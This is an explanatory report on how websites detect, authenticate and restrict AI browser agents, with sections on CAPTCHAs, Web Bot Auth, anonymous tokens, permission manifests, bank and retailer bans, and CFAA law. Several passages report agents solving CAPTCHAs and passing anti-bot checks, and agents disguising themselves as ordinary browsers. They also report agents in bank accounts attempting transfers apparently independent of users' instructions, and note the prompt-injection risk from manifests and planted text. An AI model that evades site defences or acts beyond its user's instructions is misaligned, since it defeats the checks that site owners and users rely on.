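Behaviour is also the most reliable signal when an agent runs on the user's own machine. Atlas, Comet and Claude for Chrome all ran locally in the Davis study and were still identifiable by their behaviour. But there are several reasons to expect worse results on a live website.

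The near-perfect scores came from tasks that were in the classifier's training data. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding the browser fingerprint raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. The training data also included all seven agents, but a real site will get visits from unfamiliar ones.

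Behaviour also takes time to observe. The combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and behaviour alone needed about three minutes, by which time most of the agents had finished. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for six agents, with a classifier that was 100% accurate on complete visits but had an F1 score of only a little over 0.6 after three requests. An airline that must decide at the login page would have much less behaviour to analyse than these classifiers had when they performed best.

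A delegated agent and its user may also take turns. For example, a traveller might sign in, have the agent search for an afternoon flight, and then take over to pay. Wang and colleagues labelled each session as entirely human or entirely agent, so their results don't show how a detector would classify a mixed session. An agent's maker can also change how the agent types and scrolls with any update, and Wang and colleagues expect agents to become more humanlike.

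The false-alarm rate, the share of people a detector mistakes for agents, is the number that matters most to a site's customers and the least certain one here. The combined classifier in the Davis study made no mistakes in its test, but the test included only about 109 human sessions, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.7%. The sessions also came only from undergraduates, most of whom did several each. People who navigate by keyboard because of a disability make few mouse movements, and password managers fill fields instantly, so people who use either may be more likely to set off a detector.

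### What a 1% false-alarm rate does to a large site

Suppose a site receives 1 million visits and agents make 2% of them, which is 20,000. A detector that flags 95% of agent visits catches 19,000 and misses 1,000. If it has a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 9,800 of the 980,000 visits by people. In total it flags 28,800 visits, about a third of them by people.

The result is sensitive to numbers a site may not know. The table holds the detection rate at 95% and varies the other two assumptions.

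| Visits by agents | False-alarm rate | Agents caught | People wrongly challenged | People as a share of those challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 19,000 | 980 | 5% |
| 2% | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 19,000 | 26,460 | 58% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |

The third row uses the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the Davis result. So even a detector that scored perfectly in that study might challenge more people than agents on a real site.

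How much this matters depends on what the site does next. A two-second extra check would be a minor inconvenience for 9,800 people, but closing their accounts would lock out thousands of customers. A detector also can't show whether an agent has permission to be there. At best it identifies the software, which may be working for the account's owner or for someone who has stolen the password.

### CAPTCHAs and their successors

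Websites usually try to tell people from programs with a CAPTCHA, but many common types no longer do this. *COGNITION* (2025) reports that AI models reliably solve object-recognition and simple grid-matching puzzles at low cost. A model that solves a puzzle type 60% of the time on one try will get through more than 90% of the time if the site allows three tries. Some other types, such as counting dice or matching rotated shapes, remained effectively unsolvable for the models in that study.

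Researchers have also designed puzzles around tasks that agents do badly. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people passed 98.8% of the time on the first attempt, while agents built on several models mostly failed. The agents often looked at the right part of the page but took the wrong action, such as pressing a button when they needed to drag something. Much stronger models have come out since the test in February 2026, so these puzzles may no longer work.

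Many sites now check visitors without showing most of them a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores a visit on evidence such as cookies, browsing behaviour and cursor movements, and Cloudflare's Turnstile inspects the browser and device. Another approach, proof of work, makes the visitor's computer solve a calculation before the page loads. This makes bulk scraping more expensive but has little effect on an agent acting for one customer.

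Fayolle and colleagues tested all of these defences. OpenClaw passed every one with both models tested, and so did Claude for Chrome when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A puzzle from the company Prosopo stopped the older automation tools and most of the other agents. ChatGPT agent solved that puzzle but got stuck at Turnstile. The proof-of-work check stopped none of the AI agents. The researchers could still identify the agents that had passed everything, so a site may be able to recognize an agent that its CAPTCHA fails to stop.

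The two agents that passed every test ran on the user's own machine, where the invisible checks mostly inspect the user's browser and IP address. The user can also solve a CAPTCHA by hand, as the MacStories reviewer did. A solved CAPTCHA is evidence that a person was present at that moment, but it doesn't show who will operate the browser afterward.

### How an honest agent can identify itself

The alternative is to let agents identify themselves in a way that others can't easily copy. The leading proposal is Web Bot Auth, under development by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, describes the current version. Here is how it would work for the flight change.

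1. The agent's maker creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a standard location on its own website.
2. Each time the agent requests a page, its software signs part of the request with the private key. The signature covers at least the airline's site name or the full address of the page, and it has an expiry time, preferably within 24 hours. The request also includes the web address of the maker's published key.
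3. The airline, or an intermediary such as Cloudflare, fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
4. If the signature is valid, the airline applies its rule for that maker's address, which may be to admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

A scraper can copy ChatGPT agent's User-Agent line, but it can't produce a new valid signature without OpenAI's private key. It might still reuse a signature it has intercepted. If the signature covers only the airline's name, it remains valid for any page on the airline's site until it expires. Signers can limit a signature to one page or one type of request, but the draft doesn't require them to. The draft also doesn't include a way to revoke a stolen key. The maker can only remove the key from its website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies.

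A valid signature shows that someone with the private key for a given web address signed the request. Meunier and Major write that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. The traveller's session cookie connects the request to an account, and the signature connects it to OpenAI, but neither shows that the traveller agreed to this flight change.

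The scheme also suits cloud agents better than local ones. A maker can guard a private key on its own servers, but a key shipped in a browser extension to millions of laptops would soon leak. Each laptop would need its own key, or the maker would have to sign each request remotely.

Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT agent already signs its requests, but Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't. The IETF's work may not resolve this soon, because it started with crawlers and other simpler bots. *Web Bot Auth*, the request to form the IETF group, left most "agentic" uses out of scope as too uncertain and complex.

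### Anonymous tokens

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) is a project to replace CAPTCHAs and forced logins with anonymous tokens, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. Cloudflare announced it on June 22, 2026, with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

*Building an open Agentic Internet*, a Cloudflare blog post by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, explains where the tokens would come from. Many sites already know the person behind a visit from a login or a history of purchases. For example, a shop where the traveller has bought things for years could issue a token, which the traveller's agent would present to the airline. The airline would learn that the shop, or some other issuer it trusts, vouches for the visitor, but not the visitor's name.

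PACT would therefore help the 9,800 people in the example, who could show a token and skip the puzzle. It would not distinguish them from agents, because Cloudflare intends the tokens for both people and bots whose traffic isn't malicious. It would do little for an airline that wants to keep out every agent. A token also isn't proof of personhood, which some social networks want before they open an account.

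According to a post on the blog ai.rud.is (2026), much legitimate traffic has no issuer to vouch for it, including archive crawlers, security research and people who use Tor, a browser that hides their location. The post also predicts "token farming", the bulk collection of tokens for abuse. Tying tokens to approved hardware, the obvious remedy, would bring back the problem that ended Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal that critics feared would let sites block any browser or device that lacked approval.

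### Who gets on the list?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made a broader objection to Web Bot Auth in June 2026. It accepts that AI bots can overload websites and that protecting sites from them is a worthwhile goal. But it worries that once a site can reliably identify bots, it can easily block all except those on an approved list and charge for a place on it. Large companies could pay, but researchers, archivists and start-ups often couldn't. A site could also exclude competitors or critics. EFF says the uses at risk include price-comparison services and accessibility tools for disabled people.

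Some members of the working group had doubts too. At its November 2025 meeting, several participants wanted the group to define the problem and the use cases before discussing solutions, according to minutes published by the IETF (2025). Kevin O'Connor expected the overall effect on the web to be negative, and Martin Thomson described the problem as one of reputation, in which known bots could get better service.

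Cloudflare's answer, from Galilee and colleagues, is that anyone can implement these standards and site owners can choose their own identity and payment providers, so no single company controls access. That doesn't address EFF's main complaint, because even if anyone can sign requests, a site can still refuse every signer that hasn't paid. Cloudflare presents this as a benefit. The same post describes publishers who block some AI agents and admit those that license or pay for content, and it advertises a Cloudflare product for charging agents.

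Rescorla and Barnes (2026) share the worry about discrimination against individual bots and offer a more direct answer in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. In their design, a bot registers with an "anchor", an organization that checks whether the bot meets a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a $100 payment. The bot can then show a site that it has the anchor's approval by using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the statement being proved. The site learns which anchor approved the bot but not which bot it is. The site can limit how many requests each bot makes, but it can't use the credential to block a particular one of the anchor's bots.

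Rescorla and Barnes point out that that anonymity prevents sites from keeping lists of allowed and banned bots or auditing a particular bot's behaviour. It may also make it harder for sites to notice patterns of misuse, such as the testing of stolen passwords. Sites can still discriminate by refusing a whole anchor, and small operators remain shut out if every accepted anchor charges a fee.

EFF's argument seems strongest for public pages, where an archive or a journalist has no account or other way to show a right to be there. Anonymity matters less for a delegated agent inside a customer's airline account, since the airline already knows the customer and has good reason to ask which software is changing the booking. But an approved list is still dangerous for logged-in agents, because the airline could use signatures to admit only its business partner's agent, and a customer who preferred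 another would have no say.

### Connecting the agent to a user

Web Bot Auth identifies the agent's maker, and Meunier and Major leave delegation out of scope. Other researchers have proposed credentials to fill this gap. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up its safety certifications, or whom to contact if it malfunctions. They think such IDs make most sense for systems that can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

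*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a design that also lets a website check who the user is and what the user has allowed the agent to do. It extends the login and permission systems that many websites already use, and it links three records. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, names both and lists what the agent may do. For the flight change, the token could allow one rebooking on one reservation, for up to $80, until midnight. The airline checks that the records are genuine and that the request is within the limits. If the agent tries to cancel the ticket, the airline can refuse, even if the agent is logged in.

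This is close to the scoped token that an airline can issue today. It mainly adds a record of which agent is acting and on whose authority, which would help if the traveller later disputed the charge. It takes more work for the airline, which has to support the credentials and write its permissions in enough detail to express a limit such as $80.

TinyFish, a company that sells web-agent technology, notes in its newsletter that a site can verify that an agent may buy something without knowing whether it understood what the person wanted. An agent hijacked by instructions planted in text it reads would also present valid delegation credentials. Narrow limits on those credentials would still reduce the damage, because the attacker could do only what they allow.

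### Permission manifests

A site that can recognize honest agents also needs a way to give them its rules. Those rules are often in the terms of service, which an agent may never open. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that sites publish a file called agent-permissions.json at a standard location, much as they do with robots.txt. The file would cover what an agent may do on a page, whereas robots.txt covers which pages a crawler may fetch.

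It has two kinds of rules. Resource rules concern particular buttons, links and forms, and they can include conditions such as a rate limit or a person's approval. Action guidelines describe broader conduct in ordinary language. The paper's examples would make a plausible rule set for a discussion site:

| Rule | Kind |
|---|---|
| Don't click anything that the site has marked "no-agent" | Resource rule |
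| Follow links only after a person confirms | Resource rule |
| Click "Post" at most 10 times an hour | Resource rule |
| Add "_bot" to the username when opening an account | Action guideline |
| Don't send direct messages, except to the site's administrators | Action guideline |

The file can also point agents to an API, which Marro and colleagues regard as nearly always better than clicking through pages.

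Unlike a ban, the proposed username rule would let agents open accounts as long as other users can see that an agent runs them. A site that doesn't want such accounts could use the same file to forbid registration, and the researchers' tool for writing manifests accepts that instruction in plain English. But the label depends entirely on the agent's cooperation. A site could make it more reliable by requiring a signed request at sign-up, so it would at least know which maker's agent opened the account.

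Marro and colleagues deliberately leave enforcement out of the standard. The software that operates the agent's browser can apply resource rules mechanically by checking the manifest before each click. Action guidelines go to the language model as text, and the model may not follow them. They also create a security problem, because developers are trying to train agents to ignore instructions they find on websites, including the kind a manifest contains. A hostile site could use its manifest for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues recommend treating it as untrusted input and limiting how far it can influence important actions.

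They argue that a shop or booking site that profits when an agent completes a purchase has a reason to publish clear rules, and that the agent's maker has a reason to follow them if that means fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs. They concede that the idea suits sites funded by advertising much less well, because even an agent that follows the rules doesn't look at the ads.

WebMCP, a proposal by engineers at Google and Microsoft, goes further by letting a site offer functions, such as "search flights" or "change booking", that an agent can call directly. These functions run inside the page and use the customer's existing session, so they could work for an agent in the customer's own browser. TinyFish reports that Expedia, Booking.com, Shopify and Target are among the companies testing WebMCP.

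### Where the standards stand

None of these proposals was a finished standard by late 2026.

| Proposal | What it gives the site or the agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The site learns which maker's key signed a request | IETF working-group draft of September 1, 2026; ChatGPT agent already signs |
| Private Access Control Tokens | The site learns that a trusted issuer vouches for the visitor | Announced in June 2026; the backers promise to submit it for standardization |
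| Anonymous Bot Authentication | The site learns that a bot meets an anchor's policy | Early draft of July 2026, without significant security analysis |
| Delegation credentials | The site learns which agent acts for which user, and within what limits | Research proposals; standards bodies, including the IETF, are working on the problem |
| agent-permissions.json | The agent learns the site's rules | Published proposal with sample software |
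| WebMCP | The agent gets functions that it can call directly | Community proposal on trial in Chrome 149; Firefox and Safari haven't committed |

### Agents that don't identify themselves

All of these measures depend on the agent's cooperation. Meunier and Major say that their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognize them, and that an agent can drop one identity and start again with another. A site can refuse unsigned agents, but it must first detect them, with the same error rates as before.

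When only some agents identify themselves, the detector's alarms can become less reliable. Suppose half of the 20,000 agents in the earlier example start signing their requests. The detector now has 10,000 undeclared agents to find among 980,000 visits by people. It catches 9,500 of them and still challenges 9,800 people. The site knows more about its traffic overall, but a visitor who sets off the alarm is now more likely to be a person than an agent.

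Agents also have little reason to sign if sites use the signature to block them. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, only one of their seven agents, Manus, failed to complete the tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, and the researchers think Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself. A site that wants agents to sign has to offer them something in return, such as fewer puzzles or higher limits on requests.

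An OpenClaw user who expects a refusal will have no use for such an offer. The airline can still limit that user's agent by restricting actions instead of visitors. It can cap how many bookings an account changes in a day, delay an unusual refund, or require a code from the customer's phone before a cancellation. These limits inconvenience people as well as agents, but the airline can apply them without knowing whether a person or an agent is using the account.

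## Why are shops, airlines and banks shutting agents out?

Some companies refuse outside agents instead of limiting what an account can do. In September and October 2026, soon after Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched dots, several large American companies blocked such agents or stopped them from completing transactions. Most gave security as the reason. But many of these companies also sell advertising, value direct contact with customers or have an agent of their own, which would give them reasons to block even perfectly safe agents. The scope of each restriction helps to separate these motives. For example, a shop that worries only about mistaken purchases has little reason to stop an agent from reading its prices.

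### Amazon, eBay and Yelp

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, in September after asking Meta to remove Amazon.com from it entirely (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta had refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). The block applies whether or not the customer consents to Muse's access. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and said that Muse's "continued access" violated its site policies.

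Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping agent and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). By mid-October, users of dots, xAI's Grok and Instinct's agent had already reported trouble using Amazon, according to accounts that The Verge collected and Slashdot quotes. Amazon had also sued Perplexity over its shopping agent by then.

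eBay has put its ban in its contract with users. Since February 2026, its user agreement has prohibited "buy-for-me agents" and automated processes that try to place orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission. Such a clause doesn't stop an agent by itself. eBay has to notice the agent and then block it or act against the account, so a customer could lose an account with years of good ratings over a few automated purchases.

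Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only AI agents that pay for its data licensing program, according to the report that Slashdot quotes. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, suggests that Yelp's position may be "a price list, not a principle". A fee doesn't make an agent safer, so security can't explain this rule. Yelp obviously wants to be paid for reviews that an agent would otherwise summarize for someone who never visits the site.

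Other retailers have let agents in. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreed to let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of online shops to AI agents.

### Deliberate and accidental blocks

When an agent fails on a company's website, the user often can't tell whether the company decided to exclude it. According to the report that Slashdot quotes, Delta Air Lines is preventing agents from booking tickets for users, but other accounts say only that Delta offers no integration for them. If Delta just lacks an integration, an agent using an ordinary browser might still be able to change a traveller's flight. If Delta is blocking agents, the attempt will fail, and repeated attempts might make the traveller's account look suspicious.

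Some users also say that agents can no longer use Cars.com and Amtrak. The Verge took these reports as a sign that other companies could be blocking agents quietly, but a routine change to an anti-bot filter would produce the same complaints. Walmart's checks, for instance, stopped an agent that belonged to one of its own partners, even though Walmart had no reason to block it. Neely notes that some agents set off systems built to catch scrapers and fraud, and expects people to face more of these checks too.

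Lists of sites that "block agents" probably overstate how many companies have decided to do so, because some sites block agents only through a faulty filter. A signed request or an entry on an approved list might fix that problem within days, but neither would change a deliberate ban like Amazon's.

### What the banks prohibit

The banks have been more explicit. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that letting in "just any outside agent" would be too risky for clients and the bank (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). The bank will not let outside agents move money or pay bills (PYMNTS, *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Within a week, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab took the same position on moving money (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

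*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that relies largely on unnamed sources, added Morgan Stanley to the list. It names Wells Fargo only among the banks trying to contain the risks, while *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) includes Wells Fargo among the banks locking agents out.

| Company | Reported restriction | Stated reason or response |
|---|---|---|
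| JPMorgan Chase | Refuses agents that it detects using customers' credentials; no payments or transfers by outside agents | Too risky for clients and the bank |
| Citigroup | No transfers by outside agents | Risk to customers' accounts, according to Mills's sources |
| Bank of America | No transfers by outside agents | Is writing liability rules with agent developers |
| Charles Schwab | No transfers by outside agents; blocks Muse dozens of times a week | Security |
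| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking third-party agents, according to unnamed sources | Says it hasn't observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms |
| Wells Fargo | Accounts differ on whether it blocks agents | Concern about agent risks, according to Mills |

Dozens of blocks a week is a small number for Schwab, which has tens of millions of accounts, and it includes only the attempts that Schwab noticed. JPMorgan also depends on detection, as its spokesperson told Hong that the bank refuses such agents "when we detect" them. Agents in a customer's own browser are harder to detect than those in a maker's cloud, so the bans may stop Muse more often than an OpenClaw agent whose owner has removed the approval steps.

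### Passwords, unrequested transfers and losses

Most banks require customers to log in themselves, and a Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. That advice is older than AI agents, but the new worry is what an agent might do after it logs in, especially if the user has authorized it to buy things or move money.

Mills's sources say some agents inside customer accounts have attempted actions that appeared to be independent of the user's instructions. But they also say many banks can't tell whether the user directed an agent's activity. A customer might have requested a strange transfer earlier in a chat with Meta or OpenAI, which the bank can't see. Mills gives no count of such events and no figure for losses, so the report is good evidence that bank executives are alarmed but weaker evidence that customers have lost money.

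Morgan Stanley's denial is consistent with the report that it is blocking agents, because a bank can block agents before any of them misbehaves. Some agents have also contacted banks' call centres, which a website block can't prevent.

Hong also links the banks' concern to rogue agents that gained unauthorized access to a public Medicare statistics service, and cites a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, about a criminal campaign. Three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. The campaign is a reason for banks and shops to strengthen their defences, but a ban on Muse would not have stopped those agents, because criminals were running them.

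Banks also have to consider who pays when a customer's agent makes a mistake. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, makes the bank bear most of the loss from an unauthorized transfer if the customer reports it promptly. A transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to use the account. Beliūnas argues that sharing a password with an agent can therefore shift the loss to the customer.

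Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay a $200 electricity bill and it pays $2,000. The bank could refuse a refund by arguing that the customer gave the agent access, and the customer would then have to recover the money from the electricity company or the agent's maker. It is less clear who would bear the loss if planted text tricked the agent into paying a thief, because the customer gave access only to the agent.

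If Beliūnas is right, more of the losses would fall on customers, and less on banks, than the banks' warnings suggest. Banks would still have to handle complaints and disputes, and might lose some. Bank of America's work with agent developers on liability rules suggests it doesn't consider the matter settled. Clear rules would remove one reason for a ban, because a bank could admit agents whose makers agree to pay for the agents' errors.

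### JPMorgan lets agents read but not pay

JPMorgan's spokesperson told Hong that the bank supports "customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers". These providers, such as Plaid, connect financial accounts to other companies' software. Once the customer approves the connection, the software can receive account data without using the customer's password. Muse can receive balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information through Plaid.

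JPMorgan refuses agents that log in with a customer's password, but it supports another route that could let the same agents read much of the same information. Mills says most banks have authorized read-only access or are moving toward it, and notes that they already grant it to budgeting apps such as Quicken.

This arrangement addresses the security concerns well. The bank can cut off the agent without locking out the customer, and a confused or hijacked agent can't send money through the connection. It protects the customer's information less well, because a hostile message could trick an assistant that also handles email into disclosing the balances.

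JPMorgan also earns income from the Plaid route, under a September 2025 agreement with Plaid that includes payment for access to the data. This counts against the commercial explanation that JPMorgan mainly wants to keep customers' financial data away from technology companies, because that would require closing the Plaid route too.

Another commercial motive, keeping customers' deposits, is harder to rule out. Banks profit from money that customers leave in accounts paying little or no interest. If an agent moved $10,000 from such an account to another bank paying 3%, its user would earn $300 a year in interest and the first bank would lose the deposit. An agent with read-only access can recommend this move but can't make it. JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' money between accounts, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. A ban on transfers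 by outside agents protects customers from bad transfers, but it also helps banks keep money that customers would benefit from moving to a competitor.

A narrow form of payment access would help distinguish these motives. A bank could let an agent propose a transfer to an existing payee, up to a limit, and then ask the customer to approve it in the bank's own app. This would remove most of the danger from mistakes and hijacking, so a bank that still refused would need another reason.

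In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which can analyse a portfolio, set up savings plans and place trades. Users must approve the trades, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. This suggests that banks can safely give assistants more than read-only access. But the arrangement also suits Scalable commercially, because it allows more trading on the platform and doesn't let assistants move money elsewhere.

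### Advertising, customer data and rival agents

Amazon's restriction is much broader than JPMorgan's. Amazon could reduce much of the risk to customers' accounts by keeping Muse out of them or requiring customers to confirm purchases themselves. But it asked Meta to exclude the whole site, even though anyone can view most of its product pages without an account. Amazon's concern about transparency might justify refusing agents that hide their identity, but agents could address it by signing their requests. So security explains part of the ban but probably not its full scope.

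Shops likely also shut agents out to protect their advertising revenue. Amazon took in about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay to appear near the top of its search results. A person looking for a kettle sees those sponsored products and may add something else to the order, but an agent told to find the cheapest kettle with good reviews can ignore them. If many customers used agents, sellers would have less reason to pay for the top positions.

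Customer data is valuable for similar reasons. When a person shops on Amazon, Amazon sees which kettles they considered and rejected. If they discuss the choice with Muse instead, Meta learns this and Amazon may see only the final order. Neely argues that a company that spent twenty years building a direct relationship with its customers doesn't want an intermediary to keep the data and take part of the profit. Bishop also sees the dispute as part of a larger fight over who will control the customer relationship.

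Amazon also has its own agent feature, Buy for Me, which purchases products from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Some independent shops complained in early 2026 that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon evidently accepts that an agent can complete a purchase safely on another company's site, which makes a general objection to purchases by agents hard to defend. Its concerns about Muse could still be valid, since it knows how its own agent works and can't inspect Meta's.

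eBay's wording fits a security reason better, because it singles out orders that no person has reviewed. Mistaken orders cost a marketplace money through returns and disputes between buyers and sellers. The need for eBay's permission, however, also lets it choose which companies' agents may shop there.

Business software companies have begun to limit outside AI tools too. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace messaging service, to stop other companies' software from copying and storing messages in bulk, even with the permission of the business whose employees wrote them. The rule has a real security justification, since a second copy of the messages gives thieves a second target. But it also weakens Salesforce's competitors, because Salesforce sells AI search and agents that use the same messages. An employer with years of records in Slack can't easily switch to another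 service.

### How much traffic do agents add?

Websites also object to the cost of serving agents. Some platforms claim that an agent can generate up to 20 times as much traffic as a person for the same query. That is plausible for open-ended research such as choosing a hotel, where a person may open five pages while an agent can open a hundred and reload those that fail. It is much less plausible for changing a flight, which requires a person and an agent to load about the same pages.

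The load that agents add to a site depends on how many of its visits they make. Suppose agents make 20,000 of a site's 1 million visits, and each agent visit creates 20 times the load of a human visit. The agents then create as much load as 400,000 human visits, or about 29% of the total. If they make only 2,000 visits, their share is about 4%. Because "up to" 20 times is a maximum, the typical load per agent visit is probably lower.

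Agents working for users were a small part of AI traffic in 2025, when Cloudflare found that crawlers collecting training data produced far more. A site with overloaded servers would have gained much more from limiting those crawlers than from blocking users' agents, so the 2025 figures don't support banning such agents to reduce load. The balance may have changed since Muse and dots launched in September 2026.

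In November 2026, Cloudflare listed 14 problems that AI agents create and argued that nearly all of them fall on websites (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare sells protection to websites, so it benefits when they worry about agents. Still, it is right that a site can often see which agent is visiting but not which person sent it. If one user has an agent test stolen cards and thousands of others use the same agent to buy shoes, the site may have to block or admit them all.

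Rijo describes a Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site recognize repeat visits by one user of a shared agent without using a name. The site could then act against that account alone, for example by slowing down a user who sends 10,000 requests. This addresses the concern about server load better than a complete ban does, and a limit on requests per user would also catch people who run scrapers themselves. The ID system works only if the site can trust the agent's maker to assign the codes honestly.

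### "Turning away the customer"

According to Neely, Meta argues that a company that blocks a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. That is true only if the customer doesn't come back without the agent. Someone whose agent can't use Amazon may open the Amazon app instead, and then Amazon keeps the sale and the chance to show ads. A smaller shop is more likely to lose the order, because the agent can buy the same product elsewhere.

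This may explain some of the difference between companies. Amazon has many habitual customers, so it loses little by refusing Muse. Walmart and Best Buy compete with Amazon and can win sales by admitting Muse. Banks lose even less than Amazon by refusing agents, at least for now, because few people will move their salary and mortgage to another bank so that an agent can pay their bills.

That could change if customers come to depend on agents for their finances. PYMNTS found that 37% of "AI power users" now rely mainly on AI to handle their money, though these are heavy users by definition, so the figure is weak evidence about the average bank customer. PYMNTS also found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase, which banks could support with an approval step in their own apps.

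Several industry and bank executives told Mills that a middle ground is needed, but that being too permissive is too risky for now. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are working on one possibility, a proposed protocol called Poppy. It covers how a personal agent identifies itself to a company, gets the customer's permission and carries out a task, such as buying a sweater or applying for a mortgage. Beliūnas reports that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design an official route for Meta's agent. Those banks apparently object less to agents in general than to agents that log in with a customer's password without any agreement about who pays for mistakes.

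## Can a website enforce a ban on agents in court?

Amazon can block Muse only when it recognizes the agent. Perplexity's Comet is harder to recognize, because its agent works in a browser on the customer's own computer and, according to Amazon, presents itself as ordinary Chrome. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, won an order against Comet in March 2026 and lost it on appeal in August. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the August decision as the first federal appeals ruling on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents.

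### What the CFAA requires

The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but a company can also sue under it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the company must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information that way. In practice, almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. The company must also prove losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

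Disputes about agents mostly concern access (who entered the computer) and authorization (whether they had permission from someone entitled to give it). Both are clear when a customer logs in by hand. When a customer sends an agent that the website has banned, the customer has agreed to the visit but the website hasn't, and either the customer or the agent's maker might be the one who entered. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, describes the basic issue as whether the AI company has committed a federal hacking crime.

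### From trespass to hacking law

Websites first fought automated visitors with trespass to chattels, a much older claim for interfering with someone's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), the crawler of Bidder's Edge, an auction comparison site, visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. It continued after talks about a licence failed and eBay tried to block it. The crawler made only about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling the site. The judge reasoned that other companies would copy the crawler and that together they could overload eBay. This was a preliminary ruling about bulk crawling, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it.

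In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court made trespass claims harder to win. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six rounds of critical email to as many as 35,000 of the company's workers and ignored a demand to stop. The court ruled 4–3 against Intel because the messages hadn't damaged its computers or impaired how they worked, and it didn't count the time employees lost reading them. A website can still sue for trespass over a crawler that threatens to slow its servers, but a customer's agent that changes one booking does no such harm.

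The CFAA doesn't require a slowdown, and a company can count the cost of investigating an intrusion toward the $5,000. Facebook sued Power Ventures under the act. Power ran a site that let people view their social networks in one place. Facebook users gave Power access to their accounts, and in 2008 Power used it to have promotional messages sent to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's network address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

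The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled for Facebook in 2016. Power may have thought at first that the users' permission was enough, but it had no authorization once Facebook told it to stay out. The court compared Facebook to a bank that can ban someone for turning up with a shotgun, even if a friend has lent that person the key to a safe deposit box there. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Facebook won because it had revoked Power's permission directly and Power had continued to access the site.

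*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that a person exceeds authorized access by entering an off-limits part of the computer, such as a restricted folder, not by entering a permitted part for a bad reason. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but it left open whether a contract can be a gate or only a technical barrier can.

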